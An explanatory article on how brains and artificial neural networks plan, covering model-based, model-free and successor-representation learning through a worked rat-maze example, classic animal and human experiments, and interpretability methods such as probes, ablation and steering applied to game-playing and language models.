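# Planning ahead in brains and neural networks: how decision systems represent the future before they act

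## What is planning, and how does it differ from habit?

Planning is choosing actions by working out in advance where they would lead, as when someone compares two train routes before leaving home. Someone who drives to the old office on the first day of a new job is acting from habit. A planner can adjust to a change it has only just learned about, whereas a habit adjusts slowly, through fresh practice. Neuroscientists have long asked how brains plan. Researchers now also ask whether artificial neural networks, the large webs of adjustable numbers behind programs that play chess or write text, work out consequences before they act, or whether training has stored enough good responses that they don't need to.

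Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism carries a small-scale model of the world in its head and tries out actions on it before acting. In 1948 Edward Tolman argued, from experiments on rats in mazes, that animals learn a "cognitive map" of their surroundings as well as a set of responses. In the 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote software that proved theorems by searching through possible sequences of steps. Newell and Simon went on to describe human problem solving as the same kind of search. Tree search of this kind is still the dominant framework for modelling how people plan, according to Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*.

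### A maze with four boxes

In a hypothetical maze, a rat starts in a room with two exits. The west exit opens into a west hall, which leads to a west fork, where one corridor runs to box 1 and another to box 2. The east side is a mirror image, with an east hall, an east fork, and boxes 3 and 4. Box 1 holds ten food pellets, box 3 holds four, and boxes 2 and 4 are empty. The rat cannot turn back, and a run ends once it reaches a box and eats any food there.

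A *state* is a description of the decision system's situation, which here means the room the rat is in. An *action* is something the system can do there, such as taking the west exit. The *reward* is the number of pellets the rat eats. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next, and it may involve chance. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. "Go west, then take the corridor to box 1" is part of a policy. The *value* of a state or an action is the total future reward to expect from it, with later pellets usually counting for less. A *world model* is knowledge of which state follows from which action. A rat has one if it has learned that the east hall leads to the east fork, whether or not it intends to go there.

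These quantities fit together in an equation that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward r(s,a) plus the discounted expected value of the next state. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, V(s′) is the value of being in that state, and Σ adds up the products of the two over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward is worth if it arrives one step later.

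With γ = 0.9, we can work backwards from the food. Box 1 has a value of 10, so the corridor to it from the west fork is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The west hall, one step further away, is worth 8.1, and the west exit of the start room is worth 7.29. The same calculation on the east side, with four pellets at the end, gives 3.24 for the east hall and about 2.92 for the east exit, so the rat should go west. If the floor were slippery, so that one in five attempts to go west landed the rat in the east hall, the Σ would add the values of the two halls, weighted by their probabilities. The west exit would then be worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 8.1 + 0.2 × 3.24), or about 6.42.

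V(s′) depends on what the rat will do after it reaches s′. If the rat will take the best action in every later room, V(s′) is the largest Q available in s′. If it will follow a fixed policy, V(s′) is the average of the Qs in s′, weighted by how often that policy takes each action. The two values are equal in the trained maze but differ when the food moves.

The rat's possible routes form a *decision tree*, a diagram in which nodes stand for states and arrows for actions. The start room is the root, two branches leave it, each branch splits at a fork, and the four boxes are at the tips. With K options at each of N steps, the tree contains K^N sequences. The halls offer no choice, so in this maze K = 2 and N = 2, which gives four routes. Ten such choices in a row would give 1,024 routes, and twenty would give more than a million. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that this growth makes it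 infeasible to evaluate every sequence, which is why so much research on planning concerns shortcuts. Monte Carlo tree search, for instance, simulates many futures and runs most of its simulations on the branches that have looked good so far. The Bellman equation also reduces the work where routes rejoin, because one value for a shared room can be used for every path that passes through it.

### Three rats

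Now put three imaginary rats in the maze, each with plenty of experience of both sides and each with a different method of choosing.

The first is *model-free*: it chooses from stored values or habits and does not predict the states that will follow. In the start room it has two stored numbers, 7.29 for west and 2.92 for east, and it takes the exit with the larger one. It got those numbers by trial and error. After each step it compared the stored value of the action it had just taken with the reward received plus γ times the value of the room it had reached, and moved the stored value part of the way towards that sum:

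Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)]

The term in brackets is a prediction error, and α, the learning rate, sets how much of the error the rat corrects in each update. The stored value, 7.29, contains no information about a fork, a box or pellets. This is why psychologists and computer scientists often treat model-free choice as the formal counterpart of habit. It is quick and takes almost no effort at the moment of choice.

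The *model-based* rat works out consequences using a world model, which stores the layout of the maze and the contents of each box. In the start room, it runs through the four routes, applies the Bellman equation from the boxes back to the exits, and gets the same values, 7.29 and 2.92. It has to do this at every choice. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a model-based system is slow and computationally demanding but can find good actions even from states it has never encountered, while a model-free system is fast but needs past experience.

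A rat that uses the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, falls between the two. For each room it could start from, it stores a prediction of how often it will visit each room under a given policy, with later visits counting for less. Suppose it learned these predictions while following the good policy for the trained maze, which takes box 1 at the west fork and box 3 at the east fork. Its entries for the west hall are then 1 for the hall itself (it is there already), 0.9 for the west fork, 0.81 for box 1 and 0 for everywhere else.

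The mathematics is a rearrangement of the sum that defines value. Let r be the list of rewards in each room, and let T be the table of one-step transitions under the policy, so that T(s,s′) is the chance of moving from s to s′ in one step. Multiplying T by itself gives the chances after two steps, and so on. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals learn about several kinds of reward, sets out the derivation in two lines. Value is the reward here, plus the discounted reward one step on, plus the twice-discounted reward two steps on:

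V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r

I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the room the rat is in now. The bracket adds up in the same way as the school series 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x), which gives

M = (I − γT)^−1 and V = Mr

M is the successor matrix, and each row contains one room's predictions. The rat values the west hall at 0.81 times ten pellets, or 8.1, and the east hall at 0.81 times four, or 3.24. Discounting these values by one more step gives the earlier 7.29 and 2.92.

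The method needs little computation at the moment of choice, because a single round of multiplying and adding replaces the walk through the tree. But M can take up a lot of storage. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, note that it needs one entry for every pair of states. That makes 81 entries for the nine rooms of this maze and a million for a maze of a thousand rooms. The rat can learn M without storing a map of single steps, by using the model-free learning rule to predict visits to rooms instead of pellets. Each time it moves to a new room, it shifts the row for the room it left slightly towards a target, which is a 1 in that room's own entry plus γ times the row for the room it has just entered.

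### Moving the food and blocking a corridor

All three rats go west in the trained maze, so an observer can't tell them apart until something changes. Each test below starts from the trained maze. The experimenter makes one change and lets the rat discover it only at the spot where it happened. The rat then goes back to the start room and chooses an exit. The numbers are the values it assigns to the two exits on that first choice.

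| Change | Model-free rat | Model-based rat | Successor rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | west 7.29, east 2.92: goes west | west 7.29, east 2.92: goes west | west 7.29, east 2.92: goes west |
| Ten pellets in box 3, none in box 1 | west 7.29, east 2.92: goes west (wrong) | west 0, east 7.29: goes east | west 0, east 7.29: goes east |
| Corridor from west fork to box 1 blocked | west 7.29, east 2.92: goes west (wrong) | west 0, east 2.92: goes east | west 7.29, east 2.92: goes west (wrong) |
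| Twenty pellets in box 4 | west 7.29, east 2.92: goes west (wrong) | west 7.29, east 14.58: goes east | west 7.29, east 2.92: goes west (wrong) |

After the food moves from box 1 to box 3, the experimenter places the rat directly in each of these boxes, so it learns what they now contain without walking there. The model-based rat uses the new contents in its calculation and turns east. The model-free rat has learned that box 1 is empty, but its value for the west exit is still 7.29. Even with a learning rate of 1, which replaces an old value outright, the correction moves back only one room per run. The first run corrects the fork, the second the hall and the third the start room, so the rat doesn't go east until the fourth run. With a smaller learning rate it would take longer.

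The successor rat adapts at once, although it never mentally runs through a route. The passages in the maze haven't changed, so M is still correct. Only r has changed, so the product Mr now gives the east hall a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the west hall a value of 0.

In another test, the corridor to box 1 is blocked and box 2 is still empty. The experimenter puts the rat at the west fork, where it discovers the blockage. The model-based rat removes the corridor from its map, recalculates, and goes east for the four pellets. The successor rat has corrected its row for the west fork, where it was standing, but its row for the west hall still contains 0.81 for box 1. That number is a running total over several steps, and the rat has not walked those steps since the corridor closed. It therefore values the hall at 8.1 and heads for the blocked corridor. With a learning rate of 1, one unsuccessful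 run corrects the hall's row, and each extra room between the start and the blockage would add another such run.

Russek and colleagues ran both kinds of test on simulated agents in grid mazes modelled on Tolman's. One agent, which used the successor representation, first wandered the maze at random and was then placed at a reward to learn its location. On its next trial from the start, its values pointed along the shortest path. An agent that stored ordinary values and could look only one step ahead failed this test. But when a barrier blocked the usual path and the successor agent had met it only from the neighbouring square, its values still led straight to the barrier. The researchers found no parameter settings under which a failing agent would pass, because the failures come from what the algorithm stores.

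The successor representation fails on some changes in reward as well as on changes in layout, as the last row of the table shows. Here the experimenter leaves the corridors alone and puts twenty pellets in box 4, and the rat sees them. But the rat learned M under a policy that always took box 3 at the east fork, so the east hall's entry for box 4 is zero. Twenty times zero adds nothing to the east hall's value, so the rat goes west for ten pellets. M depends on the policy under which the rat learned it, so its predictions are wrong if getting the new reward requires a different turn further on.

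If the rat had learned M while choosing at random at the forks, the entries for boxes 3 and 4 would each be 0.405. The east hall would then be worth 0.405 × 4 + 0.405 × 20 = 9.72 against 4.05 for the west hall, and the rat would go the right way. But learning M through random choices can also mislead the rat. With ten pellets in box 1 and six each in boxes 3 and 4, the same matrix gives 4.05 for the west and 4.86 for the east, so the rat goes east, away from the best box, because the matrix averages box 1 with the empty box beside it. This problem comes from the difference between the two readings of V(s′). An average over a fixed policy can be split into visits and rewards, but the value of taking the best action can't, because which action is best depends on the rewards.

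Russek and colleagues also describe an intermediate design that stores single-step transitions and recomputes M from them before each choice. A rat using this design would avoid the blocked corridor in this maze but still miss the twenty pellets in box 4, because the stored transitions reflect its old policy.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have traditionally taken success after a change in either rewards or transitions as a sign of model-based learning. Yet the successor rat succeeds after a change in rewards without any simulation. The rat is hypothetical, but *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites work by Ida Momennejad and colleagues in which people also had difficulty when transitions or the appropriate policy changed. Momennejad's group called this pattern a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

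### What counts as planning

The model-based rat did its calculation in the start room, just before choosing, which is called *decision-time planning*. It could have done the work earlier. Suppose a model-free rat also has a world model, and it rests after finding box 1 empty and box 3 full. During the rest it applies its ordinary learning rule to imagined steps: west fork to box 1, west hall to west fork, start room to west hall, then the same on the east side. Six updates in that order bring its stored values for west and east to 0 and 7.29. (In the opposite order, from the start room outwards, it would need three passes.) On the next run it turns east without deliberating, though an observer at the start room could not tell it from a rat that had just thought the choice through. This is *background planning*, the use of a world model when no choice is pending to improve later choices.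 Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from around 1990, works this way.

Planning requires more than prediction. The stored 7.29 is a prediction of reward, but it doesn't represent any rooms. A rat in the west hall might also expect the fork, in that neurons tuned to the fork start to fire early, and still choose a corridor by habit. The expectation is part of a plan only if it affects the choice, so that a different expectation would, at least sometimes, have led to a different action.

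An animal can also have a plan without having searched for one. Suppose an experimenter finds that a rat's brain represents box 1 while the rat is still in the start room. The rat may have compared all four boxes, or it may have recalled one familiar route and used its end to prepare for the turn at the fork. Both are *look-ahead*, meaning that the animal represents later states and uses them for the present choice, but only the comparison is *search*. To establish search, the experimenter would need evidence that the rat also considered the other boxes and that the comparison affected where it went. Such detailed evidence is scarce. Mattar and Lengyel (2022), in *Planning in the brain*, reviewed recordings and behaviour from several species and found that the brain represents future states in a way that fits a focused, serial search of limited depth, but they judged the data insufficient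 to settle more detailed questions about the algorithm.

Researchers draw the boundary of planning in different places. The glossary of Kuperwajs and colleagues defines planning narrowly, as making a decision by mentally simulating the outcomes of possible courses of action and then selecting the one with the highest expected value. The model-based rat plans by this definition. The rested rat does not, because it finishes simulating before it chooses, and neither does a rat that follows a single remembered route. Many researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, use the word more broadly, for any computation that uses a world model to produce or improve a policy. In this sense, the rested rat planned during its rest. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw also lean toward the broader definition in a 2026 review, which, according to Neurobriefs' *Planning in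 the Brain* (2026), treats simulating and then choosing as one kind of planning among others.

The narrow definition is useful to experimenters because they know to look for several simulated futures, a comparison, and a choice that follows from it. But it makes planning depend on when a computation happens, so a chess player who prepares an opening the night before would not count as having planned anything. The broad definition includes the chess player but leaves some cases unclear, such as the successor rat. The rat has no map of single steps and compares no simulated routes, yet Russek and colleagues concede that its way of learning is arguably not really model-free, because M is itself a kind of long-run model of transitions. The broad definition is better for comparing brains with machines, which may do their predicting at quite different times, but under it we learn little from being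 told that a system plans unless we also know what the system predicts, when it does so, and whether it compares alternatives.

The word "model-free" also needs care with artificial networks, because engineers apply it to training methods as well as to choices. In model-free training, a network learns without being given a world model or explicitly building one. The label describes how the network was trained, so the network might still have developed a way of working out where its actions lead.

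## What evidence would show that a system plans?

Researchers cannot observe planning directly, so they have to infer it. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, researchers who study people mostly do this by fitting a computational model to someone's choices and checking how well it predicts them. This works only where planning and habit lead to different choices, and the oldest experiments on planning were designed to find such situations.

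### Mazes and levers

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik described hungry rats that ran through a maze with many turns once a day. One group found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. Another group found nothing for ten days and kept making mistakes. When food appeared on the eleventh day, these rats made about as few errors on the twelfth as the rats that had been fed all along. They had learned the layout before there was any food to find, which psychologists call *latent learning*. A model-free rat could not have caught up so quickly, so rats must learn more than which turns have led to food. But a rat using a successor representation could have caught up just as quickly without simulating a route.

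Tolman and Honzik also built a detour maze, with three paths of increasing length to the same food. The two shorter paths merged before reaching the food. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* repeated the experiment with simulated animals, which had 12 trials with every path open and then 156 trials with the shortest path blocked. In the final test, the block moves to the stretch that the two shorter paths share. An animal with a map can work out that both are closed and take the longest path, whereas one that has learned only to take the middle path when the shortest is blocked will run into the block again.

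The evidence from real rats is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. Russek and colleagues describe the original results as "quite mixed". Later studies did find that animals choose the shortest remaining route, but the animals had usually discovered the barrier on a run from the start. After such a run, a rat that uses a successor representation could also choose the shortest route. In Tolman's "sunburst" maze, which tested whether rats take shortcuts, 19 of 56 rats chose the new corridor that pointed straight at the food, but *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* notes that other researchers have had difficulty reproducing the result. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* compared rats, people and simulated agents in an open arena where the obstacles kept changing. Both species moved most like agents that use a successor representation,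 though the human paths also had some features of tree search.

*Outcome devaluation* changes the value of an outcome but not the actions that lead to it. In the standard design, described in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), a rat learns to press two levers that deliver pellets of different flavours. Away from the levers, the experimenter then makes one flavour unpleasant by pairing it with illness. When the rat returns to the levers, it gets no pellets, so it can't learn from the test that one lever now leads to something unpleasant. If the rat expects a particular flavour from each lever, it will favour the lever whose pellets it still likes. If it has stored only how much reward each lever has produced, it will press both as before. A general loss of appetite wouldn't explain a preference for one lever, because it would affect both.

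Rats pass this test after moderate training but fail it after extensive training, which is the classic evidence that practice turns deliberate actions into habits. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits this discovery to Adams. A milder version of the test uses fullness instead of illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank one of two flavours of a liquid food for 45 minutes before the test, and briefly trained mice pressed the lever less after filling up on the flavour they had been working for. Failure is hard to interpret because the animal may still want the food. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Success is more informative, but the animal only needs to remember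 which flavour the lever delivers, not compare longer routes.

### The two-step task

A devaluation test yields one result per animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a task that allows a similar test on every trial. Seventeen people each did 201 trials in a brain scanner. Each trial began with a choice between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A led to one screen, say a pink one, 70 per cent of the time and to a blue one otherwise, while B had the reverse probabilities. Each screen offered two further options, each of which paid out money with its own slowly drifting probability, so participants had to keep learning.

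Suppose the better option on each screen has a value of 0.5 and the other has a value of 0.25. Suppose also that a model-free chooser stores a value of 0.5 for both A and B. The participant picks A and gets the blue screen, which is the rare result, then takes the better option there and wins a reward of 1. With a learning rate of one half, the value of that option rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

A model-free chooser gives the credit to the symbol it picked. Its value for A rises to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5, so it picks A again. A model-based chooser works out where each symbol is likely to lead (there is no discounting in this example):

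A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The win has made the blue screen more attractive, and B usually leads there, so the model-based chooser switches to B. The same reasoning applies to the other three ways the trial could have gone.

| After choosing A | Model-free chooser | Model-based chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Pink screen (common), reward | A 0.75, B 0.5: repeats A | A 0.675, B 0.575: repeats A |
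| Pink screen (common), no reward | A 0.25, B 0.5: switches to B | A 0.325, B 0.425: switches to B |
| Blue screen (rare), reward | A 0.75, B 0.5: repeats A | A 0.575, B 0.675: switches to B |
| Blue screen (rare), no reward | A 0.25, B 0.5: switches to B | A 0.425, B 0.325: repeats A |

For the model-free chooser, only the reward matters. For the model-based chooser, a rare transition reverses the effect of the reward, which statisticians call an interaction between the two. Daw and colleagues found both patterns in the group as a whole. Reward in itself made 14 of the 17 people more likely to repeat their choice, and 10 of the 17 showed the interaction, including 7 who showed both. The researchers then fitted a hybrid model, which gives each symbol the value

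Q = w Q_MB + (1 − w) Q_MF

Q_MB is the model-based value, Q_MF is the model-free value, and w is the weight on planning. The median w was 0.39, so the typical participant seemed to rely somewhat more on model-free values than on model-based ones.

### Habits that look like plans, and plans that look like habits

Many laboratories adopted the task, and some changed it in ways that seemed harmless. They had a reason to change it, because an animal would gain nothing by planning in the original version. When Akam and colleagues simulated that version, a model-based agent was rewarded on 55.7 per cent of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8 per cent. They therefore studied a simpler version with no second choice, in which common transitions happened 80 per cent of the time. One screen gave a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and the two screens swapped these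 rates over time. In this version, the model-based agent was rewarded on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4 per cent.

But in this version, the simple model-free agent also showed the interaction, although its learning rule does not use transitions. An agent that already strongly prefers one symbol is usually correct, and correct choices produce more trials in which a common transition leads to a reward or a rare one leads to no reward. The agent tends to repeat its choice after these trials because it already strongly preferred that symbol. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice was correct removes the effect. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise found that small changes in design can make purely model-free agents produce the supposed sign of planning.

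Such a correction does not help with another agent that Akam and colleagues built. This agent uses the end of one trial as the cue for the next. Through ordinary model-free learning, it learns to choose A after a reward on the pink screen or no reward on the blue screen, and B after a reward on blue or no reward on pink. These four rules reproduce every choice in the last column of the table, but the agent follows them out of habit and never works out where A or B will lead.

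Looking across several trials can distinguish this agent from a model-based one, because only the latest trial affects its choice, whereas a model-based agent's values reflect many trials. Akam and colleagues also simulated an agent that uses past rewards to infer which screen is currently yielding more reward, then applies a fixed rule for each case. Its choices looked much like a planner's even over several trials. The researchers could tell the two apart only by comparing how well each model fitted the data, which works only if someone has thought of the right alternative. Experimenters can also change the task. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version for animals in which the transitions reverse from time to time. The rule "if pink is yielding more reward, choose A" then fails as soon as A starts leading to blue.

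A purely model-based agent can also be mistaken for a partly model-free one. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) simulated purely model-based agents that misunderstood the task. One kind of agent wrongly assumed that a particular symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. Suppose the unlucky symbol is B. If the pink screen's value rises by one unit, A gains 0.7 and B only 0.15, which strongly favors A. If the blue screen's value rises by one unit, A gains 0.3 and B 0.35, which barely favors B. The agent mostly picks A, so a reward after a common transition strongly encourages it to repeat its choice, while a reward after a rare one barely discourages it. Averaged over both, reward seems to make the agent repeat its choice, which the standard analysis counts as model-free learning.

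Real participants may be confused in similar ways. Feher da Silva and Hare told people a story about magic carpets or spaceships that gave a reason for the rare transitions. The median weight on planning was 0.76 among the 21 people who heard the carpet story and 0.79 among the 24 who heard the spaceship story, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people. These groups come from separate studies, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference. The published version of the work, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020), concludes that people who get fuller instructions show little, if any, simple model-free influence. *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2020) also emphasizes explicit knowledge of how the task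 works.

A well-designed behavioural test can therefore rule out particular explanations. If an animal turns away from a devalued food, its choice depends on some prediction of the outcome, and if it keeps adjusting its choices as the transitions reverse, it is not following one fixed rule. Neither result rules out every more complex habit, and failing a test doesn't show that an animal can't plan. Choices also don't show when any planning took place. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people simulate outcomes while choosing, when a reward arrives, and during rests between trials.

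### Reading internal activity

Looking inside a system can show what information it holds and when. For neurons, the usual method is *decoding*. An experimenter records which cells fire while a rat is in each part of a maze, then fits a statistical model that estimates the rat's location from the firing. The experimenter later applies the model while the rat sits in the start room. If the estimate jumps to box 1, the cells are carrying information about a place the rat has not yet reached on this run. Some hippocampal recordings suggest that this happens. The estimate alone doesn't show whether the information is part of a plan.

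Brain scans have the same limitation. Daw and colleagues measured activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had linked to model-free learning. They found that it reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched each person's choices. This was unexpected under theories that put the two kinds of learning in separate systems. But the match is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the striatum computes the model-based values or receives them from elsewhere.

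The counterpart of a neural decoder in artificial networks is a *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from the network's activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score for each possible answer k by multiplying a list of activity values, g, by a list of learned weights, w_k, and adding up the results. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, a probe had to predict whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction.

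A probe may succeed because it has itself learned to solve the puzzle. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by training *baseline* probes on the raw board. If a baseline does as well as a probe that reads the network, the network's activity has not improved the prediction. They also kept their smallest probes to 160 weights, which leaves them little capacity to solve Sokoban. Another control trains a probe on scrambled answers to measure how much of a probe's success comes from memorising examples.

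Even a probe that beats every baseline shows only that the model's activity contains information about its future output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a language model that prints the even numbers in order, starting from 0. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers from the model's activity while it is still printing the early ones, yet the task requires no planning, since the model can add two each time. The same is true of a model that always prints the same word. Almost any predictable process would count as planning if the only test were whether its future output can be decoded.

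### Changing internal activity

To find out whether information influences behaviour, researchers have to interfere with it. *Ablation* removes a component of a network or sets its activity to zero. If a Sokoban network stops avoiding dead ends when researchers silence the activity that seems to encode its route, its good play depended on that activity. But ablation can also do general damage, just as pulling a wire out of a radio may stop the music even though the wire stored none. The evidence is more convincing if the loss is specific to the predicted behaviour and if removing randomly chosen components does less harm. A lack of effect is also ambiguous, because another part of the network may carry the same information.

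*Activation patching* is a more selective method. The researcher runs a network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as two mazes with the food in box 1 or box 3, and records its activity on each. The researcher then reruns the first maze, replacing one part of the activity with the same part from the second. If the network now heads for box 3, the copied part carries a difference between the mazes that the choice depends on. Because the copied activity comes from a real run, it is less likely than zeros to put the network in a state it would never normally reach. But the copied part might carry an instruction to turn right rather than a representation of box 3. Patching the same part in a maze where box 3 is on the left could distinguish these possibilities.

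With *steering*, the researcher adds a chosen pattern to the network's activity to push it towards a particular representation. Bush and colleagues used the weights of their own probes for this:

g′ = g + w_k

One experiment tested whether adding patterns to a network's activity could make it take the long route through a level instead of the short one. The pattern for "the agent will never step here" was added on the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the direction of the long route was added at its start. Random patterns of similar size, used as a control, redirected the network much less often. Steering shows that a pattern can change the choice. It is weaker evidence that the pattern does so in normal operation, because a strong enough push may produce behaviour that the network's own activity would never cause.

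A *lesion*, damage to a region of the brain, is the biological counterpart of ablation. Its effects are broad and may build up or fade over months as other regions compensate. A patient who does badly on a planning task may have lost the ability to simulate outcomes, or may struggle to remember the rules or care about the prize. Researchers therefore combine several tasks, as in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which included a version of the two-step task.

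*Disruption timed to neural events* gives experimenters more precise control over timing. They detect a particular pattern of firing as it begins and interrupt it within a fraction of a second, using a brief electrical pulse or light shone on neurons they have made light-sensitive. In a control condition, the animal gets the same number of pulses at other moments. If only the well-timed pulses impair its choices, then those choices depend on something about the interrupted events. This is about the best available evidence that a brief burst of activity contributes to behaviour, but the burst might serve memory rather than planning, and a pulse can also disturb neighbouring processes.

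### Two sets of criteria

Bush and colleagues' network was not built with an explicit world model, so they needed a definition of planning that doesn't presuppose one. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions and set three conditions for planning. The system must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. They used probes to look for plans and steering to test their influence. Evaluation is the hardest condition to test directly, and for it they relied mainly on examples in which the decoded plan started out along an unworkable route and then changed. These examples suggest evaluation, but a plan can also change because a better one happened to form later, without the system having judged the first.

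Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, divides the question differently, into content, computation and causal guidance. Content is information about possible later states, computation is the set of operations that construct or update that information, and guidance means that the information helps cause the final choice. Each needs its own evidence. Guidance corresponds closely to Bush's third condition, but computation is a weaker requirement than evaluation. A rat that constructs one route to box 1 when it chooses, and then follows it, would have all three of Sion's components, but by Bush's definition it would be planning only if it had also evaluated the route. The successor rat has content and guidance without constructing any route when it chooses. Bush's conditions are better for deciding whether a system plans, while Sion's categories are more useful for describing a system that has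 some of the components.

### Looking for the option a model rejected

Sion tested whether Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight language model from Google, represents future states before it answers. Each prompt described a small imaginary world with two starting actions, A and B, and rules for which state followed which until each branch ended in a reward. The model had to answer with the letter of the better action. Sion recorded the model's activity just before it answered and tested whether a probe could identify the second state along the branch the model did not choose.

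An early check had shown that the original target, the last state of the rejected branch, was flawed because in all 300 pilot worlds it was the state with the smallest reward printed in the prompt. With the new target, the probe had to choose among six candidates. Sion paired worlds that had the same best action but different rejected branches, and counted a success only if the probe was right in both, so random guessing would succeed in about 1 pair in 36 (0.028). Sion fixed the method and the pass mark before opening the test data. On 293 pairs, the probe's paired accuracy was 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer but no internal activity.

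A follow-up showed that the probe could not reliably identify even the states that the prompt stated outright, because it represented each candidate by the letters of its label, out of context. When Sion represented the candidates by the model's activity while reading them, paired accuracy rose to about 0.69. This result was also suspect, because each world had only two states at the second step, one on each branch, so a probe that recognised the chosen state could identify the other by elimination. A decoder built to do that scored 0.818.

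Sion's solution was a *paired-world control*, which is easiest to see in the maze with four boxes. Suppose box 1 holds ten pellets in each of two mazes, so the rat goes west in both. On the east side, four pellets are in box 3 in one maze and in box 4 in the other. A decoder has to identify the eastern box with the food, given only that the rat went west and that the candidates are boxes 3 and 4. Its input is the same for both mazes, so it must give the same answer for both, and that answer can be right for at most one of them. Its accuracy over any number of such pairs therefore can't exceed 0.5. A decoder that guesses at random does no better on average.

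In Sion's version, the rejected branch had two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the paired world swapped them. A language model's activity at each word depends only on the words up to that point. Sion placed the candidates before the lines that changed, and confirmed that the activity at those words was bit-for-bit identical in both worlds. A probe could therefore score above 0.5 only by using the activity just before the answer, which came after the changed lines. Even such a score would not have proved that the model had simulated the branch, because the probe might have picked up the altered rules themselves, or a route that the model had traced backwards from the reward.

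Sion also had to correct the scoring. The original plan was to count pairs in which both answers were right and to treat 0.25 as chance. But a decoder that guesses, and always gives opposite answers for the two worlds, gets both right half the time. In a simulation of such a decoder, the original rule produced a false positive every time. Before collecting the data, Sion therefore changed the rule to score each world separately against a chance level of 0.5.

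In the first round the probe failed a sensitivity check, so Sion treated that round as inconclusive. The probe passed after training on more data. It picked the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates 88.6 per cent of the time, and identified the correct continuation of that branch with 75.6 per cent accuracy. On the rejected branch its accuracy was 52.1 per cent. Chance alone would produce a result at least this far above 50 per cent about 18 per cent of the time (p = 0.18).

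This null result comes from one type of probe reading one position in one model. A probe that works for the chosen branch may miss information about the rejected one if the model encodes it differently or more faintly. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 sets of worlds would have only a 35 per cent chance of detecting an advantage as small as 0.02, so a somewhat larger experiment would not have settled the matter. When the changed lines came before the candidates, so that the activity at the candidates could differ between the two worlds, the probe's accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 0.703. A decoder given only the candidates' activity reached 0.445 in that condition. Some information about the rejected branch was therefore recoverable from the model's activity, even though the stricter comparison had not detected it.

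## How far ahead do people plan, and how do they keep the search manageable?

Asking people how many moves ahead they think is unreliable, because they may not know. Most laboratory tasks can't measure planning depth either. The two-step task contains only two choices, so nobody can plan further ahead than that, and the rodent versions have a similar limit. They can show that a rat plans, but not how far ahead it could plan. To measure depth, researchers need a task that rewards thinking many steps ahead and a way to infer a person's search from their moves.

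### Four-in-a-row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied planning with a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white pieces on a 4-by-9 board. The first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The rules are almost as simple as those of noughts and crosses, but there are about 12 million billion positions in which the game is still undecided.

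The researchers' model of a player has a quick way of scoring positions and a slower way of searching through them. The score is a weighted count of patterns on the board:

V(s) = Σ w_i φ_i(s, black) − Σ w_i φ_i(s, white)

Here φ_i(s, black) is how often pattern i appears among black's pieces in position s, and w_i is the weight the player gives that pattern. The patterns include two pieces with room to complete a line and three pieces with the fourth square empty. A further term adds value for pieces near the centre. The model also gives different weights to the patterns of whoever moves next, because that player can turn three in a row into an immediate win, whereas the opponent's three can still be blocked.

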